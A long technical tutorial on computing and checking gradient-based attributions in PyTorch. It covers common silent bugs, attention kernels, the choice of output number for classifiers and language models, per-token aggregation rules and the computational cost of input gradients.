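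Old values left in `.grad` cause another silent error. If a program calls `backward()` on zA, runs the network again and calls `backward()` on zB, `x.grad` contains (3, 6) instead of (2, 1). Explaining zA twice gives (2, 10), which ranks the features correctly but gives the wrong sizes. The code has to set `x.grad = None` between the two `backward()` calls, or use `torch.autograd.grad`. Calling `model.zero_grad()` does not help, because it resets the gradients of the model's parameters, and x is not one of them.

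Preprocessing done outside the graph gives a correct gradient for the wrong input. Suppose x1 is a length in metres that the program got by dividing 200 centimetres by 100. The gradient with respect to x1 is 1 per metre, but a user looking at the original data needs the rate per centimetre, which is 0.01. To get it, mark the raw data and convert it inside the graph:

```python
scale = torch.tensor([100., 1.])
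raw = torch.tensor([200., 1.], requires_grad=True)
(g,) = torch.autograd.grad(net(raw / scale)[0], raw)     # [0.01, 5.]
```

Dividing every pixel of an image by 255 changes only the overall scale of the gradient map. Scaling each colour channel separately changes the relative sizes of the channels' gradients. Resizing mixes neighbouring pixels, so a gradient for the resized image does not line up with the original. Rounding inside the graph, however, makes the gradient for the unrounded image zero everywhere, because PyTorch gives rounding a slope of zero.

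The hardest mistake to notice is cutting only one of several gradient paths. For example, if an `h[1].detach()` is left over from debugging in the small network, zA is still 5, but its gradient becomes (2, 4) because the path through a2 is missing. PyTorch gives no warning, because the same call could be deliberate.

Occasionally the library's own arithmetic makes the gradient wrong. Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format, and compute attention with a fused kernel, a single GPU program that avoids storing the full table of attention weights. In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 450-million-parameter model with one such kernel, FlashAttention-3. After 25 billion tokens, the size of the gradient began to climb, and it grew a thousandfold. When they recomputed the attention backward pass of two of the 24 layers in 32-bit arithmetic,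 with the forward pass unchanged, the gradient shrank by more than a factor of 100. Almost all of it had been numerical error, although nothing had overflowed. The derivatives for the inputs of a softmax should add up to zero, as 0.197 and −0.197 did earlier, and one cause of the error is that rounding to 16 bits breaks this.

Chen and colleagues studied gradients for training, but an input gradient passes back through the same layers. The failure occurs only when internal values are large and attention is concentrated on single tokens, so it is probably uncommon. It is still a good reason to repeat a surprising attribution in 32-bit arithmetic.

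### When the gradient is None or PyTorch raises an error

A complete cut is easier to find. The usual cause is code that wraps the input in a new tensor:

```python
x = torch.tensor([2., 1.], requires_grad=True)
z = net(torch.tensor(x))
torch.autograd.grad(z[0], x)             # error
```

`torch.tensor(x)` copies the values of `x` without its computation history. Converting `x` to a NumPy array and back also loses the history. PyTorch raises an error during this conversion if the tensor requires a gradient. Calling `detach()` first, the fix given in the error message, avoids the error but cuts the graph.

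If the weights are frozen, the error message is that the output does not require a gradient. Otherwise, the message is that x appears not to have been used in the graph, with a suggestion to set `allow_unused=True`, which makes PyTorch return `None` instead of raising an error. PyTorch's `materialize_grads=True` replaces `None` with zeros, and TensorFlow has an equivalent option. In attribution code, these zero-filling options can turn a broken graph into a blank saliency map that could be mistaken for a real result.

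Indexing causes the same error in a less obvious way. `torch.autograd.grad(z[0], x[1])` fails because `x[1]` creates a new tensor after the forward pass. Taking the gradient with respect to `x` and then selecting its element 1 avoids the error.

PyTorch also has two modes that switch recording off. Inside a `torch.no_grad()` block, it treats every tensor as if `requires_grad` were false. `torch.inference_mode()` is designed to be faster, but according to PyTorch's guide, tensors created in it cannot be used in recorded computations later, even after the block has ended. If one function computes an embedding in inference mode, it can therefore cause an error when other code uses it. Cloning the embedding outside the block gives a normal tensor.

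`eval()` changes how dropout and batch normalisation behave. It does not affect recording, so gradients work normally after it, though people often mistake it for a third mode that turns off recording. Nor does *inference_mode* put the model into evaluation mode, according to its PyTorch documentation.

| Call | Stops recording | Turns off dropout |
|---|---|---|
| `model.eval()` | no | yes |
| `model.requires_grad_(False)` | only where no other tensor requires a gradient | no |
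| `torch.no_grad()` | yes | no |
| `torch.inference_mode()` | yes | no |

For attribution, the usual combination is the first two rows without the last two.

In-place changes overwrite a tensor's values instead of creating a new tensor. PyTorch's ReLU saves its output `h` for the backward pass, so running `h *= 2` afterward overwrites values that the backward pass needs. To detect this, PyTorch gives each tensor a version number that increases with every in-place change. The backward pass raises an error if this number differs from the one recorded when the tensor was saved. Writing `h = h * 2` avoids the error because it creates a new tensor.

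According to PyTorch's documentation, the gradients are sure to be correct if no such error appears. This does not hold for changes made through the old `.data` attribute, which bypasses the version number. For example, running `h.data.zero_()` after the forward pass of the small network makes the ReLU rule treat both units as inactive, so PyTorch returns a gradient of (0, 0) with no error.

### Generated text and cached keys

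Attribution for a language model often starts from text the model has just generated, but the generation function usually doesn't record a computation graph. For example, `generate` in Hugging Face's Transformers library runs under `torch.no_grad()`, because a graph for hundreds of steps would fill the memory and most users don't need one. Even with recording on, the whole process would not be differentiable, because each step picks one token from a list, and this discrete choice has no derivative.

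Switching recording on for the last step alone does not solve the problem, because generation code sends only the newest token through the model and reads the earlier tokens' keys and values from a key-value cache. Each attention layer compares a token's key with later tokens to determine how much they draw on it, and the token's value is the content they receive. Keys and values can be stored because they do not change when the text gets longer.

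The stored keys and values are constants in the graph of the last step, so a backward pass from the new logit reaches the embedding of the newest token but stops at the cache. The earlier tokens therefore get no gradient, even though the prediction may depend almost entirely on the prompt. The gradient for the newest token is still exact because nothing in the cache depends on that token.

The solution is to treat the finished text as a fixed input and run it through the model once more, without a cache and with recording on. In Transformers, for a single prompt:

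```python
ids = model.generate(prompt_ids, max_new_tokens=20)
emb = model.get_input_embeddings()(ids).detach().requires_grad_()
logits = model(inputs_embeds=emb, use_cache=False).logits

t = ids.shape[1] - 1                     # position of the last token
(g,) = torch.autograd.grad(logits[0, t - 1, ids[0, t]], emb)
```

The code differentiates with respect to the embeddings because token IDs are integers, and PyTorch supports gradients only for floating-point and complex tensors. The model predicts the token at position t from position t − 1, so the code takes that token's logit from the output at t − 1. Using the output at t would give gradients for the prediction of the token at t + 1.

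One forward pass gives the logits for every step of the reply, because each position depends only on the tokens up to it. These logits match the ones from generation apart from small rounding differences. Reusing the token IDs from `generate` is safer than retokenizing the printed text, which can sometimes produce different tokens.

### Attention kernels without second derivatives

An ordinary input gradient needs one backward pass, which the fused attention kernels support. Some methods differentiate the gradient again, for instance to measure how the effect of one token changes with another. These methods need `create_graph=True`, which makes PyTorch record the first backward pass so that a second one can run through it.

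FlashAttention does not support this, as *FlashBoB* points out. In *RuntimeError*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user who tried to compute second derivatives of a GPT model got the message "derivative for aten::_scaled_dot_product_flash_attention_backward is not implemented". Another user got around it by writing out the attention calculation as ordinary matrix operations. PyTorch has such a version built in, called the math implementation, and the code can select it for the forward pass:

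```python
from torch.nn.attention import SDPBackend, sdpa_kernel

with sdpa_kernel(SDPBackend.MATH):
    z = model(x)
```

You can easily test whether another of PyTorch's fused kernels has second derivatives, because a missing one raises this kind of error instead of returning a wrong number. The calls that use fused kernels can change between versions. In version 2.14, PyTorch (2026) began sending three-dimensional attention inputs to the fused kernels on NVIDIA GPUs, while earlier versions used the math implementation. Code that took second derivatives of such inputs may stop working after an upgrade unless it explicitly selects the math implementation.

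The math implementation's memory use grows with the square of the text's length. In *FlashBoB*'s tests on a single attention layer of GPT-2 Small, ordinary automatic differentiation ran out of memory on an 80 GB GPU at 8,192 tokens, while the paper's specialised kernel reached 262,144. Morehead (2025), in *JVP Flash Attention*, offers another replacement kernel. At 128 tokens without a mask, it used 4 MB, compared with 17 MB for PyTorch's math implementation. The kernel has no attention dropout, and in half precision it failed its own gradient check for one type of mask on the shortest texts, so it is worth testing on your own inputs.

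### Captum's Saliency class

Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, puts the basic calculation into a class called `Saliency`. It expects a batch, with one example per row, and `target` selects the output:

```python
from captum.attr import Saliency

batch = torch.tensor([[2., 1.]])
Saliency(model).attribute(batch, target=0)       # [[1., 5.]]

def lead(x):
    z = model(x)
    return z[:, 0] - z[:, 1]

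Saliency(lead).attribute(batch)                  # [[1., 4.]]
Saliency(lead).attribute(batch, abs=False)       # [[-1., 4.]]
```

Here `model` is the small network from the hook example. `lead` returns a single number per example, so it needs no target. For a model that outputs a logit for every position and token, the target is a pair of indices.

`Saliency` returns absolute values by default, so its result for class A's lead doesn't show that raising x1 makes the lead smaller. Absolute values are suitable for showing where a classifier is sensitive, and Simonyan and colleagues also used them in their saliency maps. Seeing whether a word counts for or against an answer requires `abs=False`.

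Captum's `Saliency` class turns on gradients for the inputs, computes them, takes absolute values if requested, and restores the original settings. The result has the same shape as the input, so a colour image gets three scores per pixel, and the class leaves the user to combine them. `Saliency` doesn't call `eval()`, so if the model is in training mode, any dropout layers will affect the scores.

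### Checking the result with finite differences

Comparing the gradient with finite differences reveals most of the silent errors above. Changing one input at a time would take far too long for a large model, but moving the inputs along a random direction tests them all together with two forward passes. The output's slope in that direction should equal gradient · direction.

```python
def compare(f, x, g, step=1e-4):
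    v = torch.randn_like(x)
    v = v / v.norm()
    with torch.no_grad():
        slope = (f(x + step * v) - f(x - step * v)) / (2 * step)
    return (g * v).sum().item(), slope.item()

model.double()                           # the small network, in 64-bit
f = lambda x: model(x)[0]
x = torch.tensor([2., 1.], dtype=torch.float64, requires_grad=True)
(g,) = torch.autograd.grad(f(x), x)
for _ in range(5):
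    print(compare(f, x, g))
```

Each line should show the same number twice, to about ten decimal places. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding makes the agreement looser.

`compare` takes g as an argument so that it can test the numbers an attribution program produced. In the direction (0.6, 0.8), the correct gradient of zA, (1, 5), gives a slope of 4.6. A gradient added up twice gives 9.2, and the one with the missing path, (2, 4), gives 4.4. The loop tries several directions because (2, 4) and (1, 5) give the same slope in any direction with two equal entries. The function f should start from the data the scores are supposed to describe. If it starts from data the program has already preprocessed, the check will miss an error in the units.

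Dropout is easy to recognise because the two forward passes drop different units, and dividing by the small step magnifies the resulting difference. With a dropout rate of one half on h, any difference in which units are dropped changes zA by at least about 2, which gives a slope of around 10,000 or more.

For a function with few inputs, PyTorch's `gradcheck` and JAX's `check_grads` automatically compare the computed gradient with a finite-difference estimate. The two differ even for a correct gradient if the step crosses the point where a ReLU's slope changes, so a smaller step in 64-bit arithmetic is worth trying before looking for a bug.

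## Choosing the output number and the input representation

The finite-difference check shows that a gradient is correct for the function f in the code, but not that f was the right output number to explain. In the small network at (2, 1), the gradient of class A's logit, zA, is (1, 5), so a small increase in x1 raises zA. The gradient of class A's probability is (−0.197, 0.786), so the same increase makes class A less likely. Both gradients are correct, but their x1 components differ in sign because increasing x1 raises zB twice as fast as zA, and the probability depends only on zA − zB.

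### Logits, probabilities and log-probabilities

The general relation follows from the softmax derivatives in the second section: p_c·(1 − p_c) for the class's own logit and −p_c·p_j for any other logit z_j. The chain rule multiplies each of these by the input gradient of its logit and adds the results. With ∇ standing for "the input gradient of",

∇p_c = p_c · (∇z_c − Σ_j p_j·∇z_j)

∇log p_c = ∇z_c − Σ_j p_j·∇z_j

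The second line follows from the first because the slope of the logarithm at p_c is 1/p_c. The last term of the second line is the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by probability. In the example, it is 0.731·(1, 5) + 0.269·(2, 1) = (1.269, 3.924). Subtracting it from (1, 5) gives (−0.269, 1.076), which is the gradient of the log-probability and the negative of the loss gradient from the end of the second section.

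| Output number | Gradient at (2, 1) |
|---|---|
| logit zA | (1, 5) |
| probability of A | (−0.197, 0.786) |
| log-probability of A | (−0.269, 1.076) |
| lead, zA − zB | (−1, 4) |

The last three rows are multiples of one another, so they rank the inputs identically. For any number of classes, ∇p_c and ∇log p_c differ only by the factor p_c. This explains why Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, found that replacing probabilities with log-probabilities made almost no visible difference to an image classifier's heatmaps. The exception was a method that combines gradients from several inputs, across which p_c varies.

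*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings et al., 2021) found that it hardly mattered whether plain gradients started from logits or probabilities. But the paper tested two-class text classifiers that turn one score f into a probability p with a sigmoid, so ∇p = p·(1 − p)·∇f and the two gradients always point the same way. With a separate logit for each class or token, the two gradients can disagree, as they do for x1.

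Probability gradients also shrink when the model is confident. To see why, split the weighted average into the part from class c and the part from its rivals:

∇log p_c = (1 − p_c) · (∇z_c − R)

where R is the average of the rivals' gradients, weighted by their probabilities relative to one another. As p_c approaches 1, the first factor approaches zero. At (2, 3), for example, the logits are 14 and 7, and class A has a probability of 0.9991. The lead still has a gradient of (1, 2), but the probability's gradient is only (0.0009, 0.0018), and so is the log-probability's. Taking the logarithm helps only with unlikely outputs, where it removes the small factor p_c.

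A small gradient still ranks the features of one input correctly, but it makes different inputs hard to compare, and as it shrinks further, rounding can make it wrong. At (2, 9) the lead is 19, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds class A's probability to exactly 1. The softmax rule then gives a gradient of 0 for zA and a tiny negative number for zB. The computed input gradient is therefore a small negative multiple of (1, 2), while the true gradient is a small positive multiple. Differentiating the lead instead gives (1, 2).

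With more than two classes, the log-odds, log(p_c / (1 − p_c)), serve the same purpose as the lead. They equal z_c minus the logarithm of the sum of the other classes' exponentiated logits. Their gradient is ∇z_c − R, without the vanishing factor.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Much of the work on saliency maps explains a single logit, as do Sarpong and Commey for models with several classes. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) raises a basic objection. Adding any function g of the input to every logit multiplies each exponential in the softmax by the same factor, exp(g), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same at every input, but each logit's gradient changes by ∇g.

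Adding 10·x1 to both logits of the small network makes them 25 and 24 at (2, 1). Class A still has a probability of 0.731, but the gradient of zA changes from (1, 5) to (11, 5), so x1 appears to matter most. Subtracting 10·x1 instead gives a gradient of (−9, 5). All three versions of the network produce the same probabilities for every input.

A backward pass with the seed vector (s, t) returns s·∇zA + t·∇zB, so adding g to both logits changes the result by (s + t)·∇g. This change is zero when the seed's entries sum to zero, as they do for the lead (seed (1, −1)), the probability (seed (0.197, −0.197)), and the log-probability (seed (0.269, −0.269)). They also sum to zero for the log-odds, the loss, and a logit minus the average of all the logits. A single logit has the seed (1, 0), so adding g changes its gradient by ∇g.

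Nobody would add 10·x1 to a real model, but ordinary training does not remove such a term, because the loss does not depend on it. Lerma and Lucas point out that two training runs could therefore produce networks with the same predictions near an input but very different logit gradients. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), they altered VGG19, a standard image classifier, without changing its probabilities. Heatmaps based on the altered network's logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever class the network assigned to the image, while heatmaps based on its probabilities did not change.

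Logit gradients often highlight the object in a photograph, even though they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that exp(z_c) behaves like an unnormalised estimate of how common an image is among images of class c. The gradient of z_c would then point towards more typical images of that class, rather than towards what separates it from other classes.

They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They trained one network with a penalty that moved its implicit density towards the real distribution of images, and another with a penalty that moved it away. They tested each network's gradients by replacing the pixels with the smallest gradients and measuring how much accuracy remained. The first network's gradients did better than an ordinary network's, and the second network's did worst, although the second network was more accurate than the first (74.9% against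 72.2%). The first network's gradients also identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than that network's own gradients did.

This supports their explanation, at least for one architecture and small images, but they could not say why ordinary training produces the alignment. They advise against using logit gradients for interpretation and add in an appendix that loss gradients are not safe either. For instance, adding 0.001·sin(10,000·x1) to zA changes the logit by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10, and the gradients of the lead and the probability have the same problem. Unlike the shared function g, this wave alters the predictions slightly, and a finite difference with a step much longer than the wavelength would average it out.

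### Contrasting one answer with another

A language model has tens of thousands of logits, so the question "why this token?" is vague. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) made it specific by choosing an alternative token, the foil, and differentiating the model's score for the predicted token minus its score for the foil. When the scores are logits, this difference is the lead from the small network.

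"Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations" gives the example of GPT-2 predicting "barking" after "Can you stop the dog from". Without a foil (an alternative word to compare against), gradient-based scores usually peak at the last word, "from", which mainly constrains the next word to be a verb ending in "-ing". The choice of foil is part of the question, so contrasting "barking" with "crying" highlights "dog", while contrasting it with "walking" highlights "stop".

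Yin and Neubig also had ten graduate students guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with scores for the predicted word alone and 65.6% with contrastive scores. When GPT-2 was wrong, the students were right only 52.3% of the time with contrastive scores, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing. Contrastive scores also identified the words that enforce a grammatical rule more reliably, especially words far from the prediction, though this test assumes the model uses those words to make its prediction.

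A foil seems most natural when a model makes an error, because the correct answer is an obvious alternative. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to the failures of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on four benchmarks. Their output number was the logit of a wrong token minus the logit of a better one. They attributed this difference to the input with AttnLRP, which alters the backward rules.

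The researchers took the most care in choosing the two tokens. The wrong token had to be the first one where the text left a correct path. They used four language models to locate it, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two models gave the same position. The better token was the highest-ranked alternative that led to a correct continuation when substituted. If the model's own top ten contained no such token, the researchers looked in the top ten of a larger Qwen3 model and then chose one by hand. They also required a logit difference above 1, because differences of up to about 0.5 can come from number formats alone.

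| Benchmark | Failures | With a clean pair |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 (long tasks with tools) | 300 | 17.0% |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 270 | 19.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 265 | 20.8% |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% |

On GAIA2, 68% of the failures were excluded because no single replacement token made the run succeed. On EvalPlus, the larger obstacle was finding the first wrong token, and 43.3% were excluded because it could not be found. Some of these exclusions occurred because small models could not recover even after a hint. Tan and colleagues think they could relax the rule. In 12 cases they tried three other contrast tokens, and on average 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring input tokens stayed the same. But many failures build up over several steps, and they leave the use of contrasts between phrases or reasoning steps for those failures to future work.

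In most of the clean cases from GAIA2, EvalPlus and IFEval, the input scores alone were enough to find a recognisable cause. In one, the prompt forbade commas, but the 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote one after "golden halls". The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against the comma, as it clearly did in the 4-billion-parameter model, but it did not. Neither the input scores nor a trace through the layers explained many of the clean MATH failures. In one of these, the model had written that 1.0175 to the 20th power is about 1.4 and then chose 0 over 1 as the next digit, and the scores did not show how it arrived at the 0.

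Whether a cause is recognisable is partly a matter of judgement. The two annotators agreed on the type of failure in only 39% to 58% of cases, depending on the benchmark, before they discussed their categories. Agreement on EvalPlus rose to 83% afterwards. Plain gradients were less useful than AttnLRP here. In the comma case, they gave the highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean". Over 60 failures, removing the wrong prediction required masking an average of 3.7 tokens when they were selected using plain gradients, and 1.7 when they were selected using AttnLRP.

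### One logit, the whole distribution, or confidence

Sometimes no foil is natural because many next tokens would be acceptable. The Jacobian Scopes of Liu and colleagues offer three output numbers, two of which need no target token. Each is the dot product v · y, where y is the last-layer vector from which the model computes its logits and v is a direction held fixed during differentiation. Each input token's score is the length of the gradient with respect to its embedding, and each scope needs only one backward pass.

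Semantic Scope uses the output weights of one token as v, so v · y is that token's logit. The shift objection fully applies to this choice.

Fisher Scope covers the whole distribution. The obvious approach would be to measure how far the new distribution is from the original one with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and differentiate that. But the divergence is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, so it is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Liu and colleagues therefore look at its curvature. If W is the matrix of output weights, the curvature with respect to y is

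F = Wᵀ · (diag(p) − p·pᵀ) · W

where diag(p) is a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which F is steepest, its leading eigenvector, as v. Adding the same function of y to every logit leaves F unchanged.

Temperature Scope uses the length of y as the output number, as a measure of confidence. If the direction of y is fixed, increasing its length multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which sharpens the distribution. Here v is y divided by its length.

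In the small network, h = (3, 1) plays the part of y:

| Scope | Direction v | Gradient of v · h |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic, class A | (2, −1) | (1, 5) |
| Fisher | (0.447, −0.894) | (−0.447, 1.789) |
| Temperature | (0.949, 0.316) | (1.265, 1.581) |

The Fisher row is the gradient of the lead, (−1, 4), divided by √5. With two classes, the distribution can change in only one way, so attributing the whole distribution gives the same result, up to scale, as contrasting the two classes.

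The Temperature row is positive for x1, and raising x1 from 2 to 3 lengthens h from 3.16 to 4.47. But class A's probability falls from 0.731 to 0.5, because h also changes direction. The length of h tracks confidence only when its direction stays about the same, which Liu and colleagues assume in their derivation.

They recommend Temperature Scope for continuing a series of numbers, where the prediction is a bell-shaped curve over roughly 20 number tokens and "84" is one of several reasonable values. They recommend Fisher Scope for tasks such as translation. When LLaMA-3.2 translated a difficult line of Dante, the likeliest next words belonged to different phrasings, so one word's logit would have reflected only one phrasing.

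### Answers of several tokens

Each step of generation is a separate classification, as *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes it, and the text generated so far is part of its input. To explain a whole answer, the steps have to become one number. The usual choice is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, which equals the log-probability of the full answer. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this sum for the output of a language model. With `ids`, `emb` and a fresh set of `logits` from the code for generated text in the previous section, it is:

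```python
P = prompt_ids.shape[1]                  # number of prompt tokens
logp = logits[0, P - 1:-1].float().log_softmax(-1)
total = logp.gather(1, ids[0, P:, None]).sum()
(g,) = torch.autograd.grad(total, emb)
```

One backward pass is enough for an answer of any length. Methods that need separate scores for each position take more computation. For example, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which also uses second derivatives, reports that its computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of answer tokens.

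*GBC* (2026), a method for systems of several cooperating models, instead differentiates the product of the token probabilities. The product's gradient is the product times the gradient of the sum of logarithms, so in exact arithmetic the two gradients have the same direction. In practice, the computed gradient can be zero because the product is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number. For example, the product for 200 tokens with a probability of one half each is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹.

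The sum of log-probabilities has a less obvious bias toward tokens with low probability, because each token's gradient carries the factor 1 − p. If a model gives the name "Paris" a probability of 99.9% but splits its probability between "The answer is" and "It is" at the start, the scores for the full answer will mostly reflect the choice of opening words. Explaining the name requires computing the gradient from its position alone, preferably with a foil such as another city.

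A foil of several tokens needs a second forward pass, because the model has to process that answer as well. The output number is then the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other.

These gradients also hold the generated text fixed. If a model copies a number from the prompt into its reasoning, and then from the reasoning into the answer, the answer's gradient may be large at the reasoning and small at the prompt. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) addresses this problem in models that read both images and text. It scores the direct contribution of every earlier token to every later one, then follows these contributions back through the reasoning to the original input.

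### From an embedding gradient to one score per token

At the input end, a language model's gradient stops at the embedding, because a token ID is only a row number and cannot change by a small amount. The gradient has as many entries as the embedding, often thousands, while a reader usually wants one score per token. As *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) points out, this requires a rule for combining them. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists three common ones: a norm based on the squares of the entries, the sum of the entries, and the dot product of the gradient with the embedding. These rules can disagree completely, as they do for three tokens with invented two-dimensional embeddings:

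| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Length | Sum | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | (1, 1) | (3, −3) | 4.24 | 0 | 0 |
| but | (1, −2) | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 4 | −2 |
| moving | (3, −2) | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 0 | 5 |

"Slow" comes first by length, "but" by sum and "moving" by dot product.

The L2 norm, or length, of the gradient with respect to a token's embedding is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the embedding moves. It measures sensitivity and has no sign, so it can't show whether the token raises or lowers the output. Some researchers instead use the L1 norm, which adds the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

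The dot product is the embedding version of gradient times input, which multiplies each input value by its partial derivative. It gives the rate at which the output changes as every entry of the embedding is scaled up by the same factor, and it can be positive or negative. Researchers sometimes use the name "gradient times input" for different calculations. Liu and colleagues, for instance, multiply the gradient and the embedding entry by entry and then take the length of the resulting vector, which removes the sign. In models that add a position vector to each token's embedding, the dot product also depends on whether the code multiplies the gradient by the token embedding alone or by the sum, although the gradient is the same for both.

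The sum is hard to justify because it is the rate of change when every entry of the embedding rises by the same amount, and that direction has no special meaning. Rotating all the embeddings by 45 degrees, and undoing the rotation in the layer that takes them as input, leaves every prediction unchanged, but the gradient for "slow" becomes (4.24, 0) and its sum changes from 0 to 4.24. The length and the dot product stay the same.

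To measure how much the rule matters, Bastings and colleagues planted artificial tokens in the training data that determined the label, confirmed that the classifiers relied on them, and counted how often these tokens ranked highest. For BERT, a transformer, the L1 and L2 norms ranked 96% or more of them highest in eight of nine settings and 87% in the ninth. The mean of the entries, which ranks tokens exactly as the sum does, ranked 34% to 46% of them highest, and the dot product 29% to 59%.

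For an older recurrent network, the dot product found every planted token when one token decided the label. When two tokens decided it, the norms found only about half of them in most settings. No rule was best for both architectures. These were small two-class models, so the result is weak evidence about which rule suits a current language model, but it is a strong reason to report the rule along with the scores.

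### Estimating the effect of a different token

The embedding gradient can also estimate what would happen if another token stood in the same place. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the first-order formula for a small change in an embedding. Setting that change to the difference between two tokens' embeddings gives

change in output ≈ gradient · (new embedding − old embedding)

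One gradient covers the entire vocabulary. For the token at position i:

```python
scores = model.get_input_embeddings().weight @ g[0, i]
change = scores - scores[ids[0, i]]
```

`change` contains one estimate for each possible replacement. Testing them all directly would take a forward pass per token.

The estimates are rough because two embeddings are rarely close together. In the small network, for example, if a token with embedding (2, 1) is replaced by one with embedding (−2, 1), the estimated lead of class A rises from 1 to 1 + (−1)·(−4) = 5. The actual lead falls to 0 because both ReLUs switch off. The formula is therefore best used to shortlist replacements, which can then be checked with ordinary forward passes.

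### Units and zero points

For numerical inputs, choosing a representation mostly means choosing units. Measuring x2 in a unit one tenth as large changes its value from 1 to 10 and its partial derivative from 5 to 0.5. The network still computes the same thing, but x1 now has the larger derivative. Gradient times input does not change, since 1·5 and 10·0.5 are equal.

Moving the zero point has the opposite effect. If the input is x2 − 1 instead of x2, and the network adds the 1 back, the gradient stays the same. But the input's value at this point is now 0, so its gradient times input is also 0.

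| How x2 enters | Gradient of zA | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| as it is | (1, 5) | (2, 5) |
| in units a tenth as large | (1, 0.5) | (2, 5) |
| minus 1 | (1, 5) | (2, 0) |

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows the second effect on images of handwritten digits. It compares a network that receives pixel values from 0 to 1 with an equivalent network that receives them from −1 to 0. The two networks have identical gradient maps but different maps of gradient times input.

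Pixels share one unit, so the first effect rarely causes trouble with images, but it can determine the ranking in a table that mixes ages, incomes and blood pressures. A common remedy is to multiply each partial derivative by the feature's standard deviation. If x1 has a standard deviation of 10 and x2 has one of 1, the gradient (1, 5) becomes (10, 5), and x1 ranks first. Each score then describes the effect of a typical variation in that feature, provided the output stays roughly linear over that distance.

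## The cost for many inputs, outputs and examples

By the cheap gradient theorem, computing an output number and all its partial derivatives takes at most about five times as many operations as computing the output alone. This limit holds whichever output number and units the user chooses, and for any number of inputs, including the 4.1 million embedding entries of a 1,000-token prompt.

Kakade credits the theorem to Baur and Strassen (1983) and Griewank (1989). Baur and Strassen worked with functions built only from arithmetic operations. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* gives their result for polynomials, also with a factor of five, and cites a simpler proof that Morgenstern published in 1985.

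### Where the factor of five comes from

The proof counts the work for each operation in the program. The backward pass uses every connection in the computation graph once, and each use takes two operations: multiplying the incoming derivative by that connection's local derivative and adding the product to a running total. An addition or multiplication of two variables takes one operation in the forward pass and, because it has two connections, four in the backward pass. *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs* (2018) splits the factor of five in the same way.

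Some operations also need work to find the slope itself. Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Nonsmooth Automatic Differentiation*, give totals for the operations in a typical ReLU network, counting each elementary operation as one unit:

| Operation | Forward | Finding slopes | Passing derivatives back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying two variables | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
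| Adding or multiplying by a constant | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Exponential | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Logarithm | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Reciprocal | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| ReLU | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The slopes of a product are its two factors, which are already in memory, and the exponential is its own slope. The logarithm's slope, 1/x, takes one more operation. The reciprocal's slope is minus its own square, which takes two more. The sign test that computes a ReLU also determines its slope. No step takes more than five operations in total, so the whole program takes at most five times as many operations as its forward pass.

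In the small network, computing zA takes eight operations: three additions or subtractions of two variables, two multiplications by 2, one subtraction of the constant 1, and two ReLUs. The totals in the table add up to 3·5 + 2·3 + 3 + 2·3 = 30 operations, which is 3.75 times as many as in the forward pass. The actual number is lower because the count includes an addition even where a derivative has only one contribution.

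The classical theorem covers smooth functions, but ReLU is not differentiable at zero. Bolte and colleagues extended the theorem to programs with such points, including those that use absolute values or max-pooling. They showed that the limit of five also holds when the library applies the chain rule with a conventional value for the derivative at each of these points. The result equals the true gradient at almost every input. Their corresponding limit for forward mode grows with the number of inputs.

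Other sources give different constants because they count different things. According to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of work on optimisation, Baur and Strassen's constant was 3, but they counted only multiplications and divisions in which neither number is a constant. By that measure, the small network's count is zero, since it multiplies only by fixed weights. According to the survey, the theorem also holds only if the derivative of every elementary operation takes little computation to find. The limit fails if one "operation" is a call to an external program whose derivatives take a lot of computation.

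According to JAX's documentation, a vector-Jacobian product takes about three times as much computation as evaluating the function, including the forward pass. The documentation gives the same figure for forward mode, counting one unit of work for the value, one for the slope and one for applying the slope. For the matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network, an input gradient takes less computation than this estimate.

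### One dense layer

A dense layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, each of the following takes 4,096 × 4,096, or 16.8 million, multiplications per token:

| Calculation | Formula | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Output | W·x | every forward pass |
| Derivative for the input | Wᵀ·g | input gradients and training |
| Derivative for the weights | g·xᵀ | training |

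The slope of the layer is W, so finding it takes no extra computation. Computing an input gradient therefore adds about as much work as a second forward pass, for a total of two passes' worth. Training also computes the weight gradients, which brings the total to three.

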